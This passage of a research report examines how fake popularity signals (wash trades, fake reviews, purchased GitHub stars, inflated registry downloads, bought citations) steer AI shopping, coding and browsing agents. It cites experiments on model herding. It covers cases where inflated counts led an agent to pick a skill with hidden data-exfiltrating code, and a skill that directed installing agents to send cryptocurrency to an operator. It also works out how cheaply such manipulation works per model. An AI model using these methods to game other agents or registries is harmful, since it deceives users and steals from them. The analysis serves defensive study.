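Gillison reports for Reuters that their average win rate was 97.2 percent. The study selected these wallets for winning, so that rate is weaker evidence of inside information than it appears. A wallet that made a single long-shot bet and won would have a perfect rate. The researchers acknowledge that luck may explain some cases. Their criteria also miss some suspects. Prosecutors have charged an American soldier, Gannon Ken Van Dyke, with using classified information to bet on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás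 Maduro. Van Dyke, who has pleaded not guilty, isn't among the 152 because the position built up too slowly.

Large traders and bots seem to copy these wallets. Hours before the June 2025 strikes on Iran, an Orca bet on American military action. A bot then bet $200,000 on the same outcome, and a large trader bet $100,000. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* describes a similar rush before the strikes of February 2026. The order of the bets is consistent with copying, but the later bettors may also have reacted to the same news or had their own sources.

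A program that copies suspected insiders is in some ways easier to fool than one that follows a proven trader. It has to act before the event decides whether the wallet wins, so its evidence is a large bet from a wallet that bets on little else and is often new. More than half of the Orcas made their first long-shot bet within two days of opening an account. A manipulator can imitate this pattern without building a record, because a lack of history is part of what makes the wallet look like an insider's.

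### Volume from wash trading

Copying programs and their users may also use trading volume to decide which markets to watch. In *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2025) estimated how much of Polymarket's volume was artificial. Their method first scores each wallet on how consistently it closes its positions. Market makers, like wash traders, consistently close their positions, so the method then repeatedly adjusts each wallet's score toward those of its trading partners. A wallet ends up with a high score if it trades mostly with other high-scoring wallets, and the researchers count trades between such wallets as likely wash trades.

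By this measure, nearly 25 percent of Polymarket's volume from November 2022 to October 2025 was probably wash trading, and 14 percent of the 1.26 million wallets took part. Wash trading's share of volume peaked at nearly 60 percent in December 2024, fell below 5 percent by May 2025, and had risen to about 20 percent by early October. Over the whole period, it was 45 percent in sports markets and 3 percent in cryptocurrency markets. In one group, 200 wallets with names beginning "MAY" traded more than 116 million shares, almost entirely with each other, and lost a total of $57.86.

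These are estimates, since no one has a definitive list of wash trades to check them against. In many cases, direct transfers between wallets and shared naming patterns support the estimates. Some of the connected groups contained tens of thousands of wallets, about as many as it would take to produce the fifteen-win record.

Most of this trading was probably meant to earn a new cryptocurrency that traders expected Polymarket to give active users, not to deceive copiers. At the time, they could trade without fees or identity checks. The wash trading could still draw attention to a market, because Polymarket's home page by default ranked markets by their volume over the past 24 hours. Wash trading has probably become more expensive since then; Jia and Sun paid fees of up to about 4 cents on a $1 purchase in their October 2026 test.

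Wash trading could also help fake a profitable record. If one wallet sells shares to another for 40 cents and buys them back for 60, the second wallet shows a profit that the first one paid for. This is risky on a public order book because a stranger may take the cheap offer first. Sirolly and colleagues found that outsiders sometimes intercepted such trades and groups of wash-trading wallets typically lost money overall.

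### Has anyone baited the copiers?

The evidence that manipulators have deliberately baited copying programs on Polymarket is anecdotal. The best-described case comes from *Guessing Games*, by Rajiv Sethi, an economist who worked on the wash-trading study. On January 14, 2026, he writes, someone opened a Polymarket account and spent over $40,000 on about 250,000 shares that would pay out if the United States struck Iran that day. People on social media flagged the account as a possible insider's. It paid an average of 15.6 cents per share, and the price rose as high as 55 cents while it was buying. There was no strike, and the shares became worthless.

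The trader may have made money anyway. If a second wallet had bought 250,000 "no" shares when "yes" cost 40 cents and "no" cost 60, each pair of shares would have cost 75.6 cents and paid $1 whatever happened. The second wallet, which nobody was watching, would have gained more than the watched wallet lost, for a combined profit of about $61,000. Sethi calls this spoofing, although the trader completed the purchases instead of canceling the orders.

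Nobody has identified such a second wallet. Sethi thinks it quite likely that the trader had learned of a real plan to attack and didn't know it had been postponed. The visible trades fit both explanations equally well, so a follower couldn't have told which was correct at the time, and the public record still doesn't show which is.

The evidence is firmer for a related scheme aimed at sniper bots. In *Unraveling a Token Sniper Bait Operation*, the pseudonymous researcher mteam88 traced transactions in which someone created worthless tokens with features that these bots looked for. When the bots bought, the operator withdrew the currency from the pool, so the bots had nobody to sell to. The bots chose tokens by their features instead of copying a chosen trader, but the case shows that people study automated buyers' rules and build traps for them.

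Even a suspicion of bait should lower the price a copier will pay. Suppose insider-like bets win 52 percent of the time when they are genuine and 15 percent of the time when they are bait. If half of them are bait, copying one wins only 33.5 percent of the time, so a share is worth at most 33.5 cents to the copier. At 55 cents, the highest price in the Iran market that evening, copying would have lost money on average even if every such bet were genuine.

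## How strongly AI agents follow ratings and popularity counts

A program that copies trades follows one account, but most AI agents see only summary figures, such as an average rating, a number of reviews or a count of recommendations. *Social proof* is the use of other people's choices as evidence that an option is good. The cost of exploiting it depends on how much these figures influence an agent's choice, and experiments on people provide a baseline for that influence.

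### How people respond to false popularity

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers split these participants into eight "worlds", each with its own counts starting at zero, so they could watch the same market develop eight times. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, they were in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top.

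Downloads were more unequal in every world with visible download counts than in the world without them, and different songs became hits in different worlds. Ranking the songs by downloads strengthened both effects. The best songs, judged by downloads among people who saw no counts, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

The counts may have worked mainly by directing attention. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues reanalyzed the data in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (2012) and concluded that social influence affected which songs people played, but not whether they downloaded a song after playing it.

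All the counts in the original experiment were accurate. For *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts ran a sequel with 12,207 participants in which they inverted the songs' true popularity, so that unpopular songs looked like hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the market as a whole didn't settle into the inverted order, and the most appealing songs eventually recovered.

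A single fake vote can also have a lasting effect. In a five-month experiment that MIT News reported in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor randomly sorted 101,281 comments on a news site similar to Reddit into three groups. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* explains that comments in one group started with a score of +1, those in another with −1, and the rest with no planted vote. The first viewer was 32 percent more likely to upvote a comment with a planted upvote than an untreated one, and the planted upvotes raised final ratings by 25 percent on average.

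Planted downvotes had no such lasting effect. They attracted more downvotes, but also enough upvotes to cancel them out. Duncan Watts, one of the Music Lab researchers, told MIT News that this difference would be easier to explain if the site's users tended to vote positively anyway. Planted upvotes led to herding on politics, business, and culture and society, but not on economics, IT or general news.

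A planted vote might change readers' opinions, or just draw in readers already inclined to vote that way. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, reports little evidence of the second effect and concludes that changed opinions caused at least part of the result.

### Forty-eight songs and 168,480 agents

Hashemi and colleagues adapted Music Lab for language models. They generated 48 new songs so that no model could have learned from its training data which were popular. They gave the agents only the songs' titles and lyrics. Each agent had an assigned age, gender, country and taste in music. It chose four titles from the list, read their lyrics, and decided whether to recommend each song. Each recommendation added one to the count the next agent saw.

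For each of 13 models, 1,440 agents chose without seeing any counts. Another 5,760 agents, split into eight separate worlds of 720, saw the titles in random order with counts beside them. A third group of 5,760 saw the titles ranked by count. Across all models, 168,480 agents took part.

The main measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares each song's share of recommendations when agents saw counts (*p*) with its share when they did not (*q*):

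*D* = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*)

On average, *D* was about nine times as large for the models as for Music Lab's human participants when the counts were visible, and about four times as large when the counts also determined the order. These ratios exaggerate how far the shares moved. Suppose two songs would each get half of the recommendations without counts. *D* is 0.020 if counts change the split to 60–40 and 0.193 if they change it to 80–20. The second value is more than nine times the first, although the shares moved only three times as far.

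Ranking the list lowered the ratio because it affected people more than the models. The models' average divergence rose by about 65 percent, while the human figure must have nearly quadrupled. People tend to pick whatever is at the top of a list, and most of the models did this far less.

Visible counts also concentrated the recommendations on fewer songs. Without counts, the recommendations were about as unequal as if 27 of the 48 songs had shared them equally and the rest had received none. With visible counts, the equivalent number fell to 14 songs, and with ranking it fell to 10.

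Stronger models herded less. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, diverged less than half as far on average as the other eight. With ranking, GPT-5's divergence was close to the human figure, while Google's small Gemma 3 4B model diverged more than eight times as much. Across all 13 models, the correlation between a general benchmark score and divergence was −0.85 with ranking and −0.55 with counts alone, though the second correlation narrowly missed statistical significance.

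The models were also worse than people at recovering from early mistakes. Hashemi and colleagues split each world's history in half and checked whether later choices matched the songs' independent appeal better than earlier ones. Later choices matched better in 15 of the 16 human worlds. Among the models, the match improved in some worlds and worsened in others, and the average change was close to zero when the songs were ranked. Even the models that herded less didn't reliably correct themselves, though they might have in a longer experiment.

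One possible reason is that the agents saw the counts again while reading the lyrics, so popularity could influence how they judged the songs as well as which ones they chose to read. By contrast, if Krumme and colleagues are right, people who played an overrated song judged it for themselves.

Other differences between the experiments make the comparison with humans approximate. People heard the songs and could play as many as they liked, while the agents read lyrics and had to choose exactly four. Hashemi and colleagues say a matched experiment with people is needed to rule out these differences as the explanation. When agents could read 12 songs instead of four, average divergence in the ranked worlds fell from 1.19 to 0.75. Agents depend less on the crowd when they inspect more options themselves, as cascade theory would predict.

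### The influence of the first 30 agents

This experiment had no manipulator, so the best indication of what one could achieve comes from the first 30 agents in each world, about 4 percent of the total. Hashemi and colleagues correlated each song's share among those 30 with its share among all later agents. The table compares this correlation with the one between a song's popularity and its independent appeal.

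| Population | First 30 and later agents, counts shown | Appeal and popularity, counts shown | First 30 and later agents, ranked | Appeal and popularity, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Reasoning models, average | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Other models, average | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.998 | 0.12 |

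For all 13 models, early choices in the ranked worlds predicted later popularity better than appeal did. For Gemma 3 4B, early choices predicted it almost perfectly, and appeal hardly mattered.

This suggests that early fakes would work. If 30 fake agents arrived first and all recommended the same song, that song would start with 30 recommendations and every other song with none. But the correlations don't prove that such a lead would last. Real early agents run on the same model as later ones, so both would favor some of the same songs even without herding. A manipulator might be promoting a song that agents on that model would rarely choose on their own.

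A follow-up like the one with inverted rankings would test this directly. Hashemi and colleagues cite an experiment on a question-and-answer platform that comes closer, because its designers created some of the popularity themselves. In that experiment, models shifted toward options that appeared popular, but social information also reinforced the preferences they already had.

### Stars, reviews and best sellers

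Shopping agents usually see ratings and prices as well as popularity. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, built ABxLab, a tool that alters web pages before an agent sees them. In their main experiment, agents compared two similar products in an online shop and put one in the cart. The researchers tested 17 models on 50 pairs of products, sometimes adding a line of promotional text to one product's page. Thirty people also did the same kind of task.

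The table shows how much a higher rating or a promotional line raised a product's chance of being selected, in percentage points. The figures for promotional lines are averages over ten texts.

| Chooser | Higher rating | Promotional line, ordinary pairs | Promotional line, equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4 Mini | 81 | 9 | 39 |
| GPT-5 | 62 | 13 | 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47 | 37 | 56 |
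| GPT-4o | 34 | 31 | 62 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| People | 5 | 10 | not tested |

Two of the ten texts used social proof. One called the product a best seller, and the other claimed more than 50,000 buyers. The best-seller line was the third most effective, behind an endorsement from the review site Wirecutter and a "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" offer. Both lines are only claims, like the boast that Sneh and colleagues tested. But if a shop awards its best-seller label automatically, staged purchases could earn a product that label.

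The effect of ratings is more directly relevant because fake reviews change ratings. The stronger models weren't safer here. GPT-4.1 Nano ignored ratings only because it nearly always chose the first product it saw. In earlier work, Cherep, Pattie Maes and Nikhil Singh found that language models were more sensitive than people to nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented.

A strong response to ratings can be reasonable. If two products look equally good and one has a slightly higher rating, a buyer with no other information should choose that one every time. The agents had no instructions about what the user wanted, and when Cherep and colleagues added a preference, such as a tight budget, it largely overrode the other considerations. The human comparison is also weak, because with only 30 people, the 5-point effect of ratings wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero.

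Agents that follow ratings consistently are cheaper to manipulate. Cherep and colleagues found that larger differences in rating or price added little to the effect of modest ones. A seller whose product is rated slightly below a rival's may therefore need only enough fake reviews to move slightly ahead.

Allouah and colleagues offered their agents eight products in two rows of four and randomly varied each product's position, rating, price and number of reviews. The table shows how each change would affect a product that an agent chooses 10 percent of the time. Allouah and colleagues reported the figures for a higher rating and an "Overall Pick" tag, and the others are calculated from their fitted formula.

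| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating rises by 0.1 stars | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Twice as many reviews | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| Ten times as many reviews | 22% | 38% | 26% |
| Shop adds an "Overall Pick" tag | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| Moves from bottom row to top row | 27% | 24% | 14% |

The formula uses the logarithm of the number of reviews, so going from 10 reviews to 100 has the same effect as going from 10,000 to 100,000. By this formula, 90 fake reviews help a new product with 10 reviews as much as 90,000 help a product with 10,000. Allouah and colleagues assumed a logarithmic relationship when they fitted the formula, so it may not hold over such a wide range.

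Fake reviews can raise a product's rating and its review count at once. If a product has 100 reviews averaging 4.3 stars, 17 fake five-star reviews bring the average to 4.4. By the same formula, a 10 percent chance of being selected would rise to about 16 percent with Claude Sonnet 4, 17 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 22 percent with GPT-4.1. A product with 10,000 reviews would need about 1,700 fakes for the same result.

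Agents sometimes miss a small advantage in ratings. In a separate test, one of several otherwise identical products had a rating 0.1 stars higher than the rest. GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 15 percent of the time, and the older GPT-4o about 72 percent. An agent may therefore overlook a product if a manipulator gives it only the smallest possible lead.

Microsoft's simulated market, *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), offers less evidence about staged popularity. In it, agents acting for customers negotiate with agents acting for restaurants and contractors. The study examines psychological persuasion, fake credentials and prompt injection, but the business records contain no ratings or sales counts that staged purchases could inflate. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses in their search results, even when the search returned many more. This finding is relevant to popularity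 because an agent can respond only to options it considers.

### Position against popularity

Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Microphysics*, found that an item's position in a feed influenced agents' endorsements much more than its popularity did. The agents browsed a 48-item feed modeled on the social network Moltbook and chose which items to endorse. The feed appeared in a new random order each time. Depending on the condition, agents saw no likes, likes from earlier agents, or likes that the researchers had seeded.

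The agents almost always chose items from the first few positions in the feed. Items far down got practically no endorsements, even with many visible likes. Near the top, having any likes improved an item's chances of being chosen, but additional likes made no consistent difference.

This conflicts with Hashemi and colleagues' results. Their agents also saw 48 items, but when no counts were visible, most models chose about equally often from every part of the list. When counts appeared beside randomly ordered titles, all 13 models still herded. Position can't explain the herding, because a popular song was as likely to be at the bottom of the list as at the top.

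Several differences between the experiments might explain the conflict. Hashemi and colleagues' agents had to pick exactly four titles, each only a few words long, so comparing the whole list was easy. An agent browsing a feed may endorse the first few suitable items and stop. Song titles also reveal little about the songs, so a recommendation count is relatively informative, whereas a news item gives the agent more to judge for itself. Finally, Hashemi and colleagues pointed out the counts in the instructions, while likes may be one detail among many in a feed.

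The choice of model could matter as much as any of these. Pierucci and colleagues haven't published their full study, and they don't say which models they used or how many agents took part. Agents like GPT-4.1 Nano would produce a strong position effect whatever the task. For now, Hashemi and colleagues' evidence is stronger, but their task is less like browsing a social network. Running the same models on both tasks would show which explanation is right.

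The two studies also differ on whether the size of a count matters. If only the first recommendation mattered, popularity would stop distinguishing songs once most had one recommendation. The early leads in Hashemi and colleagues' worlds lasted through hundreds of later choices, which suggests that larger counts also attracted more recommendations. Allouah and colleagues' formula falls between the two, since every extra review helps, but less than the one before.

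In their experiment, moving up one row had the same effect on Claude Sonnet 4 as having 19 times as many reviews. The equivalent was about four times as many for GPT-4.1 and about twice as many for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the same move had only as much effect as about a quarter of a star for Claude, and less for the other two. Whether position outweighs social proof therefore depends on the model and on which kind of social proof the agent sees. Position also mattered when the agents received a plain text list instead of a web page, and telling them to ignore position made little difference.

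Someone who controls the order of items may also control which items an agent sees. In *Adversarial Feeds Steer LLM Agent Decisions Against Their Defaults*, Usman (2026) had agents scroll through posts for ten turns before making a decision. The model and the final question stayed the same, and only the selection and order of posts varied. As the title indicates, the feeds could steer agents away from the decisions they would normally make. Because selection and order both varied, the overall result doesn't show how much order matters on its own.

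### What the manipulator has to buy

If agents respond to counts wherever they appear, as they did in Hashemi and colleagues' experiment, a manipulator can buy a few fake recommendations early and let real agents add the rest. Attacking later costs more because the manipulator has to overcome the lead of whatever is already popular. Manipulating stronger models probably also costs more, since they herd less.

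Fake likes are much less useful if agents look only at the top of a randomly ordered feed. Suppose an agent considers just the first four of 48 items and endorses each with a 20 percent chance, or 40 percent if the item has at least one like. An item without likes is in the top four one time in twelve, so its chance of endorsement is about 1.7 percent. One fake like doubles that to 3.3 percent, and more likes add nothing. A guaranteed place in the top four raises the chance to 20 percent without any likes, and one like then raises it to 40 percent. Manipulators would therefore put almost all their effort into position.

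On many sites, likes or sales help determine position, which makes fake likes valuable again. How many a manipulator needs depends on the competition. Two or three might be enough to reach the top of a new category, but an established one may require thousands, and likes that fail to lift the item into view are wasted. If a site shuffles its list, manipulators can't buy position this way, but agents that read the whole list can still follow the counts.

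A seller can also openly buy a better position through advertising. In Allouah and colleagues' store, the benefit of moving up a row could outweigh the harm from a "Sponsored" tag. For a product in the bottom row with a 10 percent chance of selection, an ad in the same column of the top row would raise that chance to about 25 percent with Claude Sonnet 4, 20 percent with GPT-4.1 and 11 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 17 fake reviews would raise it less than the ad with Claude, slightly more with GPT-4.1, and clearly more with Gemini.

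## Fake downloads, stars and citations

People who download a programming library or cite a paper usually know something about programming or the paper's subject, so an agent has better reason to follow them than to follow reviews of a kettle, which anyone who buys one can write. Download counts, citation counts and stars on the code-sharing site GitHub all count uses by people presumed to be competent, and readers tend to take a high number to mean that those people think the work is good.

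Fakes weaken the evidence from experts' choices more than the evidence from ordinary buyers' choices. In Poojary and Berry's model, suppose honest actors are right 90 percent of the time instead of 70. If every actor is honest, one choice raises the probability that an item is good from 50 to 90 percent. If 30 percent of the actors are fakes who always choose the item, one choice raises it only to about 72 percent. With the less expert kettle buyers, the same share of fakes lowered the figure from 70 to 61 percent. A follower who wrongly believes that every download comes from an honest expert therefore overestimates the probability by about 18 percentage points, compared with about 9 for a follower who makes the same mistake about kettle buyers.

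### What each count records

Even without fakes, these counts don't measure quality. In *ADK Arena* (2026), a comparison of toolkits for building AI agents, Anthropic's toolkit had 3,300 stars but 103.8 million downloads a month, because many other packages depend on it. AutoGen, a toolkit that began at Microsoft, had 57,500 stars but 1.4 million monthly downloads. Automated build systems also raise download counts by fetching the same package repeatedly.

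Starring a GitHub project takes one click, and some users do it only to bookmark the project. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research that found only a moderate correlation between stars and actual use. It also lists the prices that star merchants advertised in July 2024.

| Count | What one unit records | What it can hide | Cost of one fake |
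|---|---|---|---|
| Registry downloads | A request for a file | Repeated requests by automated systems | Almost nothing, if the registry's checks fail |
| GitHub stars | A click by one account | Bookmarks by people who never used the project | $0.10 to $2.00 |
| Dependent projects | Another project that requires the package | Abandoned or trivial projects | The work of publishing a project |
| Google Scholar citations | An entry in a document's list of references | Criticism, or references that the text never mentions | A small fee, or the work of posting a paper |

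Dependent projects are probably the hardest of these to fake in bulk, although nothing requires the fake projects to be any good.

### The ClawHub counter

OpenClaw is an AI agent that runs on its user's computer and can handle email, files and calendars. ClawHub is its public registry of add-ons, called skills, which anyone can publish. A skill runs with the agent's access, so a malicious one can steal whatever the agent can reach.

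On March 16, 2026, the security company Silverfort told ClawHub's developers that anyone could raise a skill's download count without limit. The registry had checks against repeated downloads, but a programming error let users bypass them. The developers fixed the error in less than a day.

Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes how the company's researchers tested the flaw by publishing a skill for managing Outlook email and calendars. Hidden code in the skill sent them the user's name and network domain. They added thousands to the skill's download counter, and within minutes it ranked first in its category. Over six days, users' agents ran it about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities, including at several public companies.

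The 3,900 executions probably came from far fewer people, because one installed skill can run many times. If each user's agent ran it five times a day, 3,900 executions in six days would mean about 130 users. Silverfort reports no comparison with an identical skill that had a count that hadn't been inflated, so its test can't show how many of them would have installed the skill anyway.

The researchers then asked their own OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for email and calendar tasks. It picked the test skill, and its stated reason was that the skill had the highest score. ClawHub's search calculates this score from how well a skill matches the request and how many downloads it has. This demonstration didn't measure how often agents fall for the trick. The skill matched the request, so the agent might have chosen it even without the fake downloads, and a model's explanation of its choice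 isn't always the real reason. Silverfort sells security products, and its post advertises a plugin for checking skills.

The demonstration still shows a problem that the laboratory experiments on popularity counts don't cover. The fake downloads could influence the agent even if it never looked at the download count, because the registry had already counted them in a score. Telling such an agent to ignore popularity would do little, since it can't tell how much of the score comes from downloads and how much from relevance.

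An earlier experiment had misled people in the same way. Jamieson O'Reilly, the founder of the security company Dvuln, published a skill with a harmless backdoor when OpenClaw was still called Clawdbot. According to The Stack, O'Reilly inflated the skill's download count to more than 4,000, which sent it to the top of the registry's chart, and developers in seven countries downloaded it. O'Reilly said the registry did not limit repeated downloads at the time. The checks Silverfort found two months later suggest that the registry's developers had tried to fix this but missed one way to inflate the count.

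Researchers ran both experiments, and it is less clear how often criminals have faked ClawHub's counts. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined malicious skills on the registry from February to May 2026. It found five that the registry's screening had failed to block, but it reports no faked download counts. It also cites Bitdefender's estimate that about 17 percent of the skills Bitdefender analyzed in the registry's first few weeks were malicious. Attackers may not need high download counts if users install skills with few downloads.

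One of the five skills used AI agents to stage signals. It directed every agent that installed it to send cryptocurrency to the operator's wallet before a meme coin launched. The operator bought first, at the lowest price. Unit 42 warns that outside buyers could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for independent demand, much as copiers can mistake a creator's bundled wallets for separate buyers.

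### Six million suspected fake stars

Hao He and colleagues searched GitHub's public records from July 2019 to December 2024, which contain 326 million stars. They looked for accounts that starred one project and then did almost nothing else, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects within the same 30 days. They found 6.0 million suspected fake stars.

Some of these went to honest projects, apparently because fake accounts also star well-known repositories (GitHub's project pages) to look more like ordinary users. He and colleagues therefore counted a repository as having a fake-star campaign only if it got at least 50 suspected fake stars in some month, making up more than half of its new stars that month, and if suspected fakes were more than a tenth of its stars overall. That left 18,617 repositories and about 301,000 accounts.

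Nobody has a complete list of fake stars to check these results against, but two tests support them. The method caught 81 percent of the repositories in a malware campaign that other researchers had documented. About 90 percent of the repositories it identified as having fake star campaigns had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, compared with 5 percent in a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars.

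Fake stars were concentrated in a small part of the site. They made up less than 2 percent of all the stars in the data, but about one in six of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars in July 2024 had a fake-star campaign. At least 109 of one malware repository's 111 stars were probably fake. A follower that used the site-wide average to estimate the fake share ε would greatly underestimate it for the repositories where the estimate mattered.

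Most of the deleted repositories were named as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and He and colleagues infer that they mostly existed to spread malware. Among those still online, AI projects were the largest group after spam and malware. Their owners may have wanted to impress investors or employers, who sometimes judge a project by its stars.

A repository also keeps its stars when its contents change. One repository in the study first appeared to be a machine-learning project, and its owner added a link to malware six months later. Of its 197 suspected fake stars, 175 were still there after a year. Even genuine stars given before the change would have been judgments of the project without that link.

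#### Do fake stars attract real ones?

In a cascade, a few fake choices lead to many real ones. On GitHub, this effect appears to be weak and brief. A study by He and colleagues estimated how the stars a repository gained in one month predicted the real stars it gained later. In their preferred model, doubling a month's real stars is associated with about 29 percent more real stars the next month, while doubling its fake stars is associated with only about 5 percent more. After two months, the relationship for fake stars reverses, and repositories with twice as many past fake stars gain about 3 percent fewer real stars.

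These correlations don't show that fake stars cause the later decline, because an owner who buys stars may also be bad at running a project. But the fakes could plausibly fail because developers who visit a repository can also see whether anyone reports bugs or contributes code, and those who try the software find out whether it works. About 70 percent of the software packages linked to fake-star campaigns had no other package depending on them.

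Malicious repositories could infect users long before the effect of fake stars wore off, since about 84 percent of the repositories with fake-star campaigns were active for less than ten days. Very few campaigns reached a wide audience, however. Hao He and colleagues found only 78 of the repositories on GitHub's list of trending projects, though their archive of the list covered just five programming languages.

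#### A malware campaign with several fake counts

*Fake GitHub Stars and AI Videos Mask a Crypto Clipper* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a 2026 campaign that combined fake stars with other staged signals. Check Point Research traced a program that replaces a cryptocurrency address on the victim's clipboard with the attacker's, so payments go to the attacker. The attacker offered it as a trading bot or a tool for predicting gambling games. The GitHub repositories had fake stars and copies, and the project pages on SourceForge, another software site, showed 44,485 downloads. Most came from Android devices, although the program had no Android version.

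The attacker also planted "safe" votes on VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. Check Point warns that these votes, together with low detection rates, can lead reputation-based security software to let a malicious file through. Such software may be a better target than a person because it acts on the votes without checking who cast them. Mascellino doesn't say how many victims the campaign had or which of its fake signals persuaded them.

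### What coding agents choose

Coding agents install packages too. The available studies show that language models favor popular packages, but they don't show that star or download counts cause this preference.

*How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) examined the Python libraries that models recommended for questions from the programming site Stack Overflow. The median recommended library had 6,962 stars and 1,140 dependent projects. Models could produce this pattern without seeing a star count, because popular libraries appear more often in their training data, which the study names as a likely influence.

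In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025), each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries across hundreds of varied tasks. Agents working on real projects vary more. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) counted 3,988 different external libraries in code changes that agents had submitted to such projects. One reason may be that an agent working on an existing project often has to use the libraries already there.

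None of these studies changed the count that an agent saw. A direct test would offer agents the same packages with randomly assigned star and download counts, as Allouah and colleagues did with products and reviews. The closest evidence so far comes from Silverfort's single demonstration and an experiment by Sneh and colleagues, in which agents were more likely to choose a tool if its description claimed many users.

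Fake counts should work better on agents that search a registry when they need a package than on agents that recall one from training, because the searching agents, or the registry's ranking, use the current number. Buying 6,962 stars, which would cost between about $700 and $14,000 at the advertised prices, wouldn't put a package into the code that existing models learned from. He and colleagues' results suggest that it wouldn't bring enough real use to influence future models much either.

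### Citations for sale

Universities use citation counts when they hire and promote, which gives scientists a motive to inflate them. *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed faculty at ten leading universities. Most respondents considered citations when judging candidates, and over 60 percent of those got the numbers mainly from Google Scholar. Only 574 people replied to more than 30,000 emails, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

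Google Scholar counts references in almost any scholarly-looking document it finds online. *The Google Scholar Experiment* (Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas, 2013) inflated these counts with false papers. A decade later, Ibrahim and colleagues invented a scientist at an invented university and had ChatGPT write 20 papers under that name. The papers cited only one another and nonexistent papers. After the researchers posted them on sites that host papers without peer review, Google Scholar credited the scientist with 380 citations and ranked them 36th in the field of "Fake News".

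One of the sites deleted the papers two weeks later, but their citations stayed in the count. A manipulator could therefore post papers, wait for the count to rise, and remove the evidence.

The researchers also bought 50 citations for the invented scientist from a company that advertised a "Citations Booster" service. The citations came from five papers, four of them in the same issue of a journal that mostly publishes chemistry. Two of the five papers cited none of their listed references in the text. Other authors' work appeared repeatedly in the same reference lists, which suggests that the company was serving several customers at once.

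Ibrahim and colleagues propose finding suspicious profiles with a citation concentration index, the largest number *n* such that *n* papers each cite a scientist at least *n* times. One scientist they investigated had an index of 45, meaning that 45 papers each cited that scientist at least 45 times. Among scientists with at least 100 citations, about 99 percent have an index of 12 or less. But a real scientist who bought citations as the researchers did would be hard to spot this way, because 50 citations from five papers can't produce an index above 5.

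A stricter database filters out many fake citations, but it also leaves out many ordinary ones. Scopus, which indexes only journals that a board has approved, was missing 96 percent of the citations that five suspicious authors had received in their peak year and 43 percent of those received by comparable authors with normal records.

### Which papers language models cite

Language models seem even more biased toward highly cited papers than scientists are. For *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (2025), Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues removed the references from 166 machine-learning papers and asked GPT-4 to suggest replacements. The suggested papers that existed had a median citation count 1,326 higher than that of the original references. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for year, venue, title length and number of authors.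 GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 behaved similarly.

*How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025) was a larger follow-up in which GPT-4o suggested references for 10,000 papers from many fields. Fewer than half of the suggested references existed. Of those that did, about 90 percent were among the most cited 10 percent of papers in their field and year. More than 60 percent were in the top 1 percent, over twice the rate for human authors.

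In both studies, the models worked from memory, without a search tool or citation counts. They probably favored highly cited papers because those papers appear so often in their training data. Buying fifty citations in an obscure journal would hardly change how often a paper appears there.

More recent models also favor certain papers when citation counts are hidden. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 120 real papers on one machine-learning topic, gave them invented authors and random years, and hid their publication venues and citation counts. Eleven models from three companies each saw 30 papers at a time and could cite at most ten. The 12 papers cited most in the experiment received between 23.3 and 30.2 percent of all citations, compared with the 15.6 percent expected if the models had chosen at random. The models largely agreed on which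 papers to favor.

Eight experts showed no such shared preference when they chose from some of the same lists, although one person made most of the choices. Alemohammad and colleagues can't tell whether the models' preference reflects scientists' past citation habits or a shared standard for how a citable paper reads. Either way, a finding that models cite popular papers doesn't prove that they respond to citation counts. The shared preference also suggests that someone who wants citations from models might do better to study the abstracts they prefer and write similar ones, which would be persuasive writing rather than a staged signal.

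Models that help write papers may also make citation counts less informative. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) hid citations in 1,746 papers on language processing and had six models write replacements. The models cited popular and older work more than the human authors had, and criticized it less. If scientists adopt such suggestions, more of a paper's citations will result from its existing popularity, and fewer will come from people who disagree with it. Bought citations could also lead to further citations, if they made a paper popular enough for models to start suggesting it.

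### Fake references shown to model judges

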